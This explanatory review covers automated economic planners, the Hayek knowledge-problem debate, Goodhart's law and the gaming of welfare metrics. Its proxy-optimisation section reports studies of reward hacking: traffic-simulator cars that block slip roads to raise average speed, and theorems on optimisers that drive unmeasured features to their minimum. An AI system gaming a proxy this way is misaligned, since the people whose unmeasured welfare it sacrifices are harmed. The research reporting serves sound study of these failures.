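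The Saez tax fell short partly because its formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher rate on the most skilled builder also hurt the poorest workers, although they earned far too little to pay it. The builder bought less wood and stone, so prices fell and the workers who collected these materials earned less. A standard statistical estimate put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the Saez formula worked best with a value of around 3. Zheng and colleagues used the better value in their comparison, so the planner's advantage did not come from a poor elasticity estimate.

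The planner set the highest marginal tax rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and the lowest rates just below and just above that range. Zheng and colleagues could not give an intuitive explanation for this pattern. The best schedule also changed when they moved the most skilled workers to a different part of the map. A minister who adopted such a schedule would have trouble defending it to people with middle incomes, and it might not suit a country whose conditions differed from those in the simulation.

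The high-earning workers learned to cut their tax by bunching their income into some years and earning little in others. In a simplified example, the tax rate is 10% on the first 40 coins, 60% from 40 to 160, and 10% above that. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 152 in total. A worker who earns 320 in one year and nothing in the next pays 92, because half of the income is taxed at the top bracket's 10% rate. If the rates rose steadily instead, at 10%, 30% and 60%, the first worker would pay 80 and the second 136. That is probably why Zheng and colleagues saw no bunching under a version of the US federal income tax, whose rates rise with income.

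Nobody programmed the workers to shift their income, and the planner's taxes produced the highest welfare even though they did. The planner had an advantage that a government would lack, because the workers were already shifting their income while it was still learning. Real taxpayers can also emigrate, hire an accountant or hide their earnings, which these workers can't, and a planner can only prepare for the responses that its simulation allows.

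Zheng and colleagues write that their results are a first step and not ready for use as real policy. They want larger simulations, fitted to real data, and tax policies that people can understand.

### Learning what people will vote for

Somebody had to choose a social welfare function for the AI Economist. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tried to avoid that choice by training a planner to win votes.

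Volunteers played an investment game in groups of four. Each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10. Each player could keep coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a redistribution rule shared it out. After ten rounds under one rule and ten under another, the players voted on which to use in a final, paid round.

The researchers first recorded how people played and trained neural networks to imitate their contributions and votes. The planner then searched for the rule that won the most simulated votes from these networks. New volunteers tested the rule, and the researchers used their choices to improve the networks, then repeated the process.

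The final rule beat three standard ones. It won 66.2% of votes against equal shares for everyone, and 60.8% against a libertarian rule that gave each player 1.6 times what they had put in. The closest rival, which Koster and colleagues call liberal egalitarian, paid people according to the proportion of their own coins that they contributed. Under that rule, a player who gives 2 coins out of 2 is paid more than one who gives 5 out of 10. The planner's rule won 54.5% against it overall, but 47.4% when the poorer players had only 2 coins each, too close to half to count as a clear loss.

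The winning rule was a variant of liberal egalitarianism. It rewarded people for the share they gave, but returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. Human referees trained for an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won, but 63.3% of players preferred the planner's rule to theirs.

Koster and colleagues also trained a second planner on simulated players who only maximised their own winnings, and this produced the most useful result for judging other simulations. When the starting amounts were unequal, this planner learned to pay the three poorer players and neglect the richer one, which should have secured enough votes to win, three out of four. But with real people the richer player soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and the poorer players lost out too. Overall, 57.2% of volunteers preferred the rule that the first planner had learned from imitations of real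 people. When everyone started with the same amount, the two rules did about equally well.

Democratic AI changes the planner's target but doesn't measure welfare any better, because a vote shows which of two rules people prefer, not how well their lives go under either. Pursuing this target can also benefit a majority at a minority's expense, as Koster and colleagues acknowledge. They reject the idea of "AI government" and present their method as a way to design policies for elected officials to consider.

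### Planners built on language models

More recent planners use language models instead of networks trained from scratch. A researcher gives the model a written description of a worker and asks how many hours that worker would choose to work. Another copy of the model acts as the planner. It takes in a record of past tax rates and the welfare that followed, and proposes new rates.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers in this way, with skills drawn from US census data. The workers chose to work between 0 and 100 hours a week, and the planner could move each of seven tax rates by up to 20 percentage points at a time. In the main version, a worker's utility also depended on whether the language model judged that the worker would be satisfied with the tax system. This is closer to a satisfaction survey than anything in the AI Economist.

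The planner's schedule raised social welfare by 93% compared with actual US tax rates, while a Saez-style schedule raised it by 114%. The Saez formula also did better in a simpler version with three tax brackets. These results do not support the claim in Karten and colleagues' abstract that their planner improves on Saez solutions. In both cases, however, the search for the Saez schedule started from the language model's answer, so the planner contributed to the Saez results. This suggests that a small language model can get fairly close to a good tax schedule, and that conventional methods can then improve it.

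The size of the gain depends heavily on how the researchers described the workers to the model. One description is of an entrepreneur who works more than 60 hours a week and feels that higher taxes punish success. The simulated entrepreneurs' dissatisfaction with higher rates therefore partly repeats what the researchers wrote.

Karten and colleagues also found that the planner did better when it waited longer between tax changes. When it changed taxes every 8 steps, it reached 62% of the best achievable welfare, because it was learning from misleading results produced before the workers had finished adjusting. With 128 steps between changes it reached 90%, and waiting longer brought no further gain. Real people may take years to adjust if they need to retrain, move house or have another child, whereas a simulated worker can adjust within seconds of computing time.

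*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a fuller economy with prices, savings, interest rates and unemployment. Its 50 households, each played by a language model, decided every month how much to work and spend, and reviewed their past decisions every quarter. The planner's score was the product of equality and productivity over 120 months. The planner did about as well as the Saez tax and US rates for the first 40 months, and better than both after that. It achieved this mainly by equalising incomes more when production was stable and less when production fell. Inflation, which was not part of the score, was about 8% under the planner, and the Saez tax controlled it better.

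Language models do not necessarily behave like people when they have money to spend. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 of them in a simulation of the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses and no planner. The researchers tracked every rupee over 91 runs, most of which lasted two simulated weeks.

In one experiment, 20 of the 100 residents received 5,000 rupees each. Almost two weeks later, they still had 96.7% of the money. By two separate estimates, they spent 3–4% of it, whereas human households typically spend 20–50% of a windfall. The comparison is rough, because studies of human households often last months, but the gap is large. In another experiment, tourist arrivals rose twelvefold. Business revenue rose to 4.6 times its previous level, but wages barely changed and owners changed only about 0.3% of their menu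 prices.

A planner trained in this simulated town would learn that cash grants do almost nothing for local shops and that tourism does nothing for wages, and neither lesson would be safe to apply in the real Pokhara. When the researchers replaced the simulation's language model with another, median wealth fell by 23% and the number of residents who moved up or down the wealth ranking rose by 62%. Wang and colleagues found that their planner still outperformed the alternatives with a second language model. That is reassuring about its rank, but a government would also need to know the size of the effects.

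A language model acting as planner may have its own biases. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had 20 large models allocate tasks among 12 smaller models of differing ability. Giving most of the work to the ablest models raised output per unit of cost, while spreading it more evenly was fairer. The score multiplied output per unit of cost by fairness, much as the AI Economist multiplied productivity by equality.

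| Method of allocation | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give each task to whoever has had fewest | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Favour the most productive | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| Best language model (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Choose at random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Lowest-scoring language model (GPT-5 High) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Fifteen of the 20 models scored below random choice, and all of them scored below the simple rule of giving each task to whoever had received fewest. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models favour efficiency over equality. However, the models had access to only the last three rounds of the record, which may have made it hard for them to share tasks evenly. The models also date from 2025, so the ranking is out of date. A more lasting concern is that the researchers could easily shift the models' choices. Instructions that threatened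 a penalty for inequality made allocations fairer, and limiting the models to short answers made allocations less fair. An official who wrote such instructions could change a policy without changing the stated objective.

### What simulated people can show

Simulations are good at exposing mistakes in a policy before it takes effect. The AI Economist revealed a way to avoid tax and showed how taxing the rich could hurt the poor, and both problems follow from incentives that exist outside the simulation. A government could look for the same problems in its own plans. It would have much less reason to trust a predicted gain of 8%, because that figure depends on all the researchers' assumptions about how people behave.

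Two of these simulations give opposite results for an economy without taxes. Abolishing taxes always produced the highest productivity in the AI Economist, since workers kept everything they earned, but the lowest in Wang and colleagues' simulation. Wang and colleagues measured productivity as average wealth instead of total income, and gave their households savings and a labour market. They regard the result as evidence that their simulation is the more realistic. But neither simulation can establish what abolishing taxes would do in a particular country, and planners trained in the two simulations would start with opposite estimates of the effect.

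Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that reinforcement learning algorithms can settle on a poor policy with no outward sign of failure, and that small programming details can decide whether they work at all. Their successes also depend on accurate simulators, which a more powerful planner would still need.

Democratic AI came closest to closing the gap between simulated and real behaviour, because the researchers repeatedly tested its rules on new volunteers and used the results to correct the simulated players. But the test was a game that lasted under half an hour and paid at most £8. A government could similarly pilot a planner's proposals in a few towns, though it would wait much longer for results.

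None of these experiments tests whether a metric captures welfare, because the researchers defined welfare themselves. In the AI Economist, work makes a worker's life worse, while in Shi and colleagues' benchmark it is the benefit that the models share out. Both assumptions are reasonable for their purpose, and real people have jobs of both kinds. The simulated workers have no friendships or health outside the formula, so the planner can't damage them while raising the score.

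### Can a planner know enough?

Economists argued about what a planner could know long before anyone could build an automated one. According to Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, the debate began in Vienna after the First World War, when Otto Neurath claimed that the war had shown central planning to be feasible and that money might become unnecessary. Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920 that planners could not use resources sensibly without market prices for things like machines and land. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that a planning board could set the prices itself if it had enough information.

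In 1945, Friedrich Hayek objected that the board could never have this information. Much of what matters in an economy is what he called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shopkeeper knows which customers will pay late, and a haulier knows which lorry is coming back half empty. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but can't easily put it into words. Most of it goes out of date before anyone could send it to a capital city. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions.

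Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI weakens both parts of this objection. It can turn local knowledge into data, for instance by learning an expert's habits from recordings of their work, and it can process far more data than any group of officials. They point out that Walmart's headquarters can already use sales records to learn much of what only a local shopkeeper used to know.

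Their model compares a headquarters with N local managers. Suppose that coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of each manager's effort by λ, that a manager working alone can achieve a fraction α of the uncoordinated value, and that headquarters can keep track of K of the N branches. If local knowledge can be transferred, central control is certain to produce more in total when

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

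With 100 branches and an α of 0.2, if headquarters can keep track of only 20 branches, coordination must multiply the value of effort about sixfold before the condition holds. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, an improvement of about 20% is enough. Where local knowledge can't be transferred, the model gives the opposite result, that local managers should stay in control. Hayek reached the same conclusion, so the disagreement with him is about how much knowledge AI can transfer.

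The model describes ownership within a business, and the paper somewhat boldly applies it to whole societies. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb has "quibbles" with the leap to Hayek and socialism. He also argues that knowledge could flow the other way, from the centre to individual businesses. A café owner with a capable AI could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain's head office does, and might no longer need the chain. On this view, AI makes central planning both easier and less necessary.

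Hayek's followers have a more basic reply. In Knowledge Problem, the economist Lynne Kiesling argues that data can't fully replace knowledge, which also involves interpretation and judgement. A price records what people were willing to give up for something, and they work that out by facing the choice. Before then, their preference may not exist, in which case a computer can't collect it. Kiesling concludes that an AI can't work out what resources are worth without people's own judgements.

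### A welfare target instead of production quotas

Hayek's objection is strongest against a planner that sets production quotas. Such a planner needs information about leather supplies, worn-out machines and the sizes of people's feet to decide how many boots a factory should make. A planner with a welfare target can leave production decisions to the market and control only taxes, benefits and public services. The AI Economist's planner never learned how skilled each worker was. It only had to learn how workers responded to taxes, because they used their knowledge of their own skills when deciding whether to build or collect wood.

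How much information a welfare planner needs depends on what it controls. Suppose its goal is to improve the lives of families in poor housing. If it pays them an allowance, it needs a good estimate of how the money will affect them on average. Each family can then decide how to spend the money using what it knows about its own life, such as that the grandmother downstairs looks after the children. If the planner assigns flats instead, it needs information about the grandmother, or it may move the family somewhere warmer but too far from her, leaving the parents unable to work.

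AI would help with this, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect. A housing system could ask every family about childcare and record the answers, which no official has time to do. Other knowledge is harder to collect because it does not yet exist. A couple may not know whether they would like living near one partner's parents until they have tried it. The planner could predict this from the experience of similar couples, often more accurately than the couple could. Its predictions would be less accurate for people with unusual tastes, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept.

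Kiesling's argument does not rule out such a planner, since the planner can learn from choices after people have made them. But the argument does give a reason to leave people plenty of choices. If the planner assigned every flat, it would soon have no new evidence about where families choose to live.

In one respect, a planner needs to know more to meet a welfare target than to meet a production quota. It can't directly count how well people's lives are going, as it could count boots, and it has no prices to guide it on the parts of life that markets don't trade. An annual satisfaction survey might show that a town is doing badly without showing whether the cause is damp housing, debt or loneliness.

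Neurath held that needs have no common unit, in money or anything else. Suppose one plan would heat 10,000 more homes and another would give 2,000 lonely pensioners regular company. A planner could predict both outcomes perfectly and still have no common unit for comparing them. Neurath was defending planning, but his argument counts against any planner that maximises a single score.

Supporters of the WELLBY can answer that life satisfaction already reflects how people weigh such things. The WELLBY gives a planner a usable unit, which may be the best available, but its exchange rates are as uncertain as the relative effect sizes that Kaiser and Lepinteur examined. Neurath preferred to compare whole plans by what each would provide. A modern planner could do this by searching for several good plans, listing their effects on heating, health and loneliness separately, and leaving the choice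 to ministers.

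## Why maximising an incomplete measure can make people worse off

Ministers can compare a handful of plans effect by effect, but an automated planner searching through thousands needs a score to rank them by, and any score leaves something out. A survey that doesn't measure loneliness may still describe a town fairly well, but a planner that maximises the survey's results could make residents lonelier, even if they, the programmers and the officials all behave honestly.

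### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart met a version of this problem in British monetary policy. He wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down "once pressure is placed upon [them] for control purposes". He had in mind relationships, such as that between interest rates and the demand for money, that hold until a central bank tries to base policy on them. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim (2020) writes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that the social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have had the idea before Goodhart, though Campbell was mostly worried about people exploiting the measure.

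*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that the law covers. One involves people with aims of their own. The other three can occur even when nobody is trying to cheat.

Selection on noise can make a scheme's measured gain exceed its true gain. Suppose a planner pilots many schemes whose true effects on life satisfaction average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points, and that measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.09. If the planner picks the best of 100 pilots, the winner's measured gain will on average be about 0.38 and its true gain about 0.24, because it is probably both a good scheme and a lucky one. If the planner picks the best of 10,000, the averages will be about 0.58 and 0.37. The larger search widens the gap between measured and true gains, but residents still gain more from it.

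This result depends on the kind of error. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) proved that when true effects and errors both follow a normal curve and the true effects vary more, true value keeps rising as the planner raises its minimum score, even though the score becomes nearly useless for telling the top candidates apart. But suppose a typing mistake occasionally adds five points to a pilot's result. A planner that picks the highest scores from 10,000 pilots will mostly pick typing mistakes, and searching more pilots won't help. Majka and El-Mhamdi also constructed a case where the largest errors tend to fall on the worst options, so raising the minimum score drives true value down to its lowest level.

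A planner can also make people worse off by extending a pattern beyond the range of past data, even when the data are accurate. For example, a city's records may show that homes with fewer draughts are warmer and have more satisfied residents, but include no completely sealed homes. A planner that extended this pattern would seal every home completely, and many would become damp because they had no ventilation.

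*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) demonstrated this in a traffic simulator. With ordinary human drivers, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. The researchers trained a few self-driving cars to maximise average speed. The cars blocked the slip roads, so motorway traffic flowed freely while the vehicles behind them never got on. By the researchers' measure of commuting time, this was about 25 times worse than ordinary driving. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), an earlier study of the same simulator, found this behaviour in larger neural networks, so a proxy that works with one planner may fail with a more capable one. But in an Atari game that the study also tested, the proxy and the true goal stayed aligned as the networks grew.

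Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that a correlation observed under the old policy places no constraint on the true value of actions that policy never took. Past data therefore can't put an upper limit on how much harm those actions might do.

The third mechanism is a broken causal link. Pupils who attend more lessons tend to learn more, partly because interested pupils do both. Manheim notes that if a school starts enforcing attendance, the extra pupils may sleep or disrupt the class, which could leave everyone learning less. A planner can cause this failure even when it understands the causes perfectly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of windmills, which can slow the wind that their builders measured when choosing the site. Similarly, a training certificate that raises wages when one worker in ten holds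 it may do little once everyone does.

### What happens to the things nobody measured

These mechanisms explain why a score and welfare diverge, but not whether people end up worse off than if nobody had optimised anything. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a mathematical model to find out.

Their model describes the world as L features, and people want more of each. The proxy measures only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one feature means less of another, and each feature has a lowest possible level. They proved that if the planner settles on the state with the highest possible proxy score, every unmeasured feature will be at its lowest level.

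Suppose the metric covers income and warmth but not companionship, and the planner has supposedly reached the highest possible score with one day centre for pensioners still open. It could score higher by closing the centre and spending the savings on heating, so the earlier score was not the highest. The same argument applies to any unmeasured feature, however much people value it and however little heating the savings would buy.

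Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and they value the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. If no amount can fall below zero, the best the site can do is 5 of each, or 20 in total. A system that maximises only the first two will provide about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of about 14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the example with every possible pair of measured features, and the total always ended up below its starting level.

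The proof assumes that every unmeasured feature uses up resources the planner could spend elsewhere. This is true of a day centre but less obviously true of a friendship, since ending one saves the planner nothing. The model also lets the planner change every feature freely, whereas a planner that only sets tax rates cannot directly close a day centre. Real planners would therefore probably leave some unmeasured features alone, at least until those features interfered with improving the measured ones.

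Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that, even within the model, driving a feature to its minimum need not be bad, and they add a condition under which it is. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to be true when each extra unit of a feature brings less benefit or requires a greater sacrifice than the last. If the condition holds and some unmeasured feature can fall far enough, maximising any incomplete proxy will eventually push welfare below any given level.

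In a pandemic simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, a planner chose how strict a lockdown should be. It was trained on a proxy measure that left out the political cost of the restrictions. On the full measure, where higher is better, it scored −29.57, while the baseline policy scored −12.26. A planner trained on the full measure scored −2.65, so the first planner's low score came from the omission rather than a lack of competence.

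### When people end up worse off

Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts that unmeasured features fall to their minimum but objects to the added condition. The harm it predicts depends on some feature being able to fall low enough, and in practice the minimum may be high enough that people still end up better off. The condition also can't hold if there is any limit to how bad things can get, but proxies can clearly fail even when there is such a limit.

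Neth, a philosopher, proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every achievable state where welfare is highest, at least one unmeasured feature is above its lowest level. Maximising the proxy then can't produce the best possible result. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, holds if some unmeasured feature is now above its lowest level and every achievable state with that feature at its lowest would be worse than today. Maximising the proxy will then eventually leave people worse off than when the planner started.

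In Neth's example, only happiness, x, and beauty, y, matter. Value is x + y, neither can be less than zero, and limited resources mean that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of happiness or beauty takes twice the resources of the one before. The best achievable outcome is about 3.32 units of each, for a total value of 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so the planner maximises happiness alone and ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, for a total value of 4.25.

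Whether that is a loss depends on where the planner began. The table assumes that it leaves beauty alone until it needs the resources.

| | Starting at (3, 3) | Starting at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 6 | 4 |
| Value when spare resources run out | 6.58 | 6 |
| Value when x is at its maximum | 4.25 | 4.25 |

People lose 1.75 overall when they start from (3, 3) and gain 0.25 when they start from (2, 2). In both cases things get better before they get worse, and most of the damage comes at the end. Both routes pass through (4, 2), where the value is 6, and raising happiness by the last quarter of a point then uses up both remaining points of beauty.

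Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, because the best achievable state includes some beauty. Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3), because from (2, 2) a world with plenty of happiness and no beauty is slightly better than the present one.

For the regional government with two million adults, Actual Balance would hold if no affordable amount of warmth and income could make up for having no company. This is plausible in a fairly comfortable region, but less plausible where many people are freezing. It is a claim about people's lives, so no theorem can settle it. The condition requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, so doubts about whether the points on a welfare scale are equally spaced don't affect it.

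A broad metric leaves fewer things unprotected. People's life satisfaction depends partly on how much company they have, so a planner maximising it would have some reason to keep the day centre open. It would have no such reason to protect people outside the survey, such as children and care home residents, or things that people value but that don't make them more satisfied.

### How often it happens in reinforcement learning

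Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a planner reaches the outcomes that Neth's conditions concern. They represent every possible policy as a point inside a many-sided solid, with coordinates that record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and policies further in that direction score higher.

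If the directions of the proxy and the true goal are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction at first improves the true goal as well. Eventually the planner reaches a boundary of what is possible. It then moves along the boundary in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest, which may lead away from the true goal. It may reach several more boundaries, and each change of direction could also turn it away from the true goal. The same thing happens in Neth's example, although the boundary there is curved. Moving right from (2, 2) raises the true value until the planner reaches the resource limit at (4, 2), and moving down the curve then lowers it.

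Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy ends up lowering the true reward in small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees. They made the proxies by blending each true reward with another random one in varying proportions. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. It was less likely to fall when the proxy's direction was close to the true reward's, and the problem was less severe when the program gave less weight to the distant future.

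The 19.3% figure isn't an estimate of how often welfare metrics would fail, because officials choose metrics for a reason, whereas these proxies were partly random. It also counts any fall from the peak as a failure, even if the final result was better than the start. By this standard, Neth's planner fails from both starting points, although it leaves people better off when it starts from one of them.

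A proxy can mislead even if it is wrong in very few places. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes three proxies that matched the true reward except for a bonus on three moves. The policies that scored best on these proxies ranked at the 12th, 17th and 19th percentiles for true reward. The bonuses were chosen to have this effect, so the result shows that such errors are possible but not that they are likely.

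The number of policies available matters too. Researchers call a proxy "hackable" if it ranks any policy above a better one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems that Joar Skalse and colleagues published in 2022. When a planner can vary its policies continuously, every useful proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true goal does. With a finite list of policies, an imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists, although officials would still have to find it. This is a reason to have a planner choose from twenty written proposals instead of inventing its own. But the 2026 paper found no similar guarantee when the planner's model of the world may also be wrong. A proxy that misranks one pair of policies may still lead to a good choice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that hackability alone doesn't establish whether the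 chosen policy is beneficial or harmful.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers planners much more capable than any in use. It proves that, under certain conditions, maximising almost any fixed measure of outcomes leads to catastrophe unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Acting at random is safe under the same conditions, because reaching an extreme outcome takes skill. The paper is concerned with situations where the vast majority of possible outcomes are worth far less than the present. This assumption resembles a very strong form of Actual Balance, and is more plausible for a system that could rearrange the whole world than for one that can only adjust benefits. The paper also proves that a planner with the right limits on its capability produces valuable outcomes, which strengthens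 the case for proxies.

### The case for using proxies anyway

Defenders of metrics can accept all these theorems, because the theorems are mostly about planners that optimise to the end. In Neth's example, a planner that started at (2, 2) and stopped at (4, 2) would raise the value from 4 to 6, even though its proxy ignores half of what matters. Similarly, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that in their model, any increase in a suitable proxy close to the starting point also increases welfare, provided the proxy covers the features where extra resources do the most good and the planner wastes no resources.

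Laidlaw and colleagues found some experimental support for moderation. When they penalised planners for straying too far from the baseline, the same flawed proxies produced better results than the baseline did. The best pandemic score improved from −12.26 to −10.24, and the commuting measure improved by about half. However, these results are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers identified using the true score. A government would have no true score, and it would struggle to notice when a proxy had started to do harm, because the harm would be to things it wasn't measuring.

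Avoiding proxies has drawbacks too. Manheim, who has written at length about how metrics fail, also credits them with improvements in medicine, public safety and education. Neth's framework can be used to compare the losses from using a proxy with the losses from avoiding it. In the example, fully maximising the proxy produces about 2.4 points less than the best achievable value. If finding out what really matters and maximising that would lose more than 2.4 points, fully maximising the proxy is the better choice.

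Ministers who work without metrics also leave things out. They may hear more from homeowners who write letters than from tenants who don't, and nobody can check how much weight they gave each group. The theorem about unmeasured features supports measuring more, because those are the features a planner sacrifices. If officials left loneliness out of the planner's objective because every loneliness survey is crude, nothing in the objective would favour keeping the day centre open. Including a crude survey would at least make the closure count as a loss.

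## How citizens and officials game a welfare metric

Once a loneliness survey counts towards the planner's objective, the citizens who answer it and the officials who run it have a reason to influence the result. Citizens can give whatever answer suits them, and officials can change whom they ask or what they record. This is the form of Goodhart's law in which people distort a measure to serve their own aims. The evidence for such gaming is much better for poverty scores and public-service targets than for happiness surveys.

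### Misreporting happiness

People have little reason to lie about their satisfaction when nothing depends on the answer. Frey and Gallus (2013) argue in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* that this changes when a government makes national happiness its main goal. A left-wing voter under a right-wing government may report less happiness than she feels, to signal disapproval, and a right-wing voter may report more. Lying has no downside for them except perhaps some guilt, because nobody else can observe how satisfied they are.

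Random influences on answers, such as the weather, tend to cancel out in an average, but political ones may not. Frey and Gallus say that nobody can predict the direction of the error, because it depends on how many people exaggerate each way and by how much. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people in the regional survey take a point off their answers to punish the government, and 200 add a point to support it. The mean falls by 0.1, which is as much as the planner was supposed to raise it in three years.

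Frey and Gallus give no figures for how often people would misreport their satisfaction. Their argument rests on incentives, and one person's incentive is weak, since changing an answer from 7 to 0 lowers the mean of 1,000 answers by only 0.007. But people vote in elections they are very unlikely to decide, so they might misreport anyway. Misreporting would also be hard to detect. If opposition supporters gave lower answers, they might be lying, or they might really be less satisfied because their party lost.

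Money could be a stronger motive than politics. If a planner sent extra funds to the least satisfied towns, residents of every party would have a reason to give low answers. In an experiment in Indonesia, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards, in randomly selected provinces, to the census it used to target aid, which covered 25 million households. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, found that households in those provinces reported fewer televisions in a separate survey six months later. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, put the under-reporting at 16%.

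The effect later faded, and television sales did not change, so people seem to have temporarily hidden their televisions from interviewers instead of going without. This suggests little harm to the wider economy, but it makes the survey less trustworthy. Interviewers would be even less likely to notice that someone is happier than they say.

### A poverty score in Colombia

In the 1990s Colombia began using a poverty score to decide who could receive subsidised health insurance. The score ran from 0 (poorest) to 100 (least poor), and urban families qualified with 47 or less. It was based on interviews that municipal officials organised and processed. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million urban residents interviewed between 1994 and 2003.

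At first many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities conducted unusually many interviews just before mayoral elections. Some time after July 1997, the national government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more people scored just below the cut-off than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years.

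Camacho and Conover looked for explanations other than manipulation. They checked the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found that the formula itself did not produce a jump at 47. They also applied the formula to national household surveys, whose respondents had no benefit to gain, and again found no jump. A recession in 1999 could have made more families poor, but it would not have made their scores bunch just below the cut-off.

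About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% scored below the cut-off, compared with half of the people in a national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but their records all showed the same schooling, earnings and possessions, the same score of 31, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. Some households probably lied too, and there were stories of families hiding assets or borrowing children, but households could not have organised these matching records on their own.

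The jump at the cut-off was larger where the previous mayoral election had been closer, though only in the six months before a new election. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could still help their party or a preferred successor. Municipalities with more community organisations and newspaper readers had slightly smaller jumps, which suggests that scrutiny reduced gaming a little.

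By a rough estimate, officials changed the scores of three million people, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover leave open whether this made Colombians worse off. Officials may have improved the targeting if they lowered the scores of families whose needs the formula had missed, but if they rewarded political supporters, they took money from people who needed it more. In 2003 the government introduced a new questionnaire and kept its formula secret.

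### Paying people to change how they use their phones

Secrecy makes gaming harder, but it also prevents people from checking or challenging decisions about them. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested whether an organisation could publish its formula and still limit gaming. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, Kenya, and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use. They modelled the experiment on lenders that use phone records to decide how much someone can borrow.

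The researchers first measured how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks they paid participants to change one behaviour, such as receiving more calls, and in others they paid only for taking part. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. Complicated patterns, such as how much the length of calls varied, were harder to change than simple totals. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

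In the second stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, then about $10, if the app classified them from their phone use as having a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers compared two kinds of formula. They fitted the ordinary kind to people's normal behaviour, and the robust kind to a prediction, based on the first-stage measurements, of how people would behave once they knew the formula.

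For income, the ordinary formula paid about 0.6 cents for each call a participant made and deducted 0.4 cents for each text they sent. The robust formula paid nearly as much for calls but cut the deduction for texts to 0.1 cents, because people could easily send fewer. It also deducted another 0.1 cents for texts sent or received in the evening, which were harder to change.

Some participants saw only the prize on offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator for trying out different numbers of calls and texts. Among those who saw only the prize, just 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that earned more money, compared with 75.4% among those who saw the formula. The table gives the typical error in the payments, averaged over all the characteristics.

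| | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary formula | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust formula | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary formula increased the error by 23%. Switching to the robust formula at the same time limited the increase to 9.3%. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed formulas was too small to rule out chance. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so the predictions were poor even without gaming, and the robust formula did not fix that.

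### Meeting a target and missing the point

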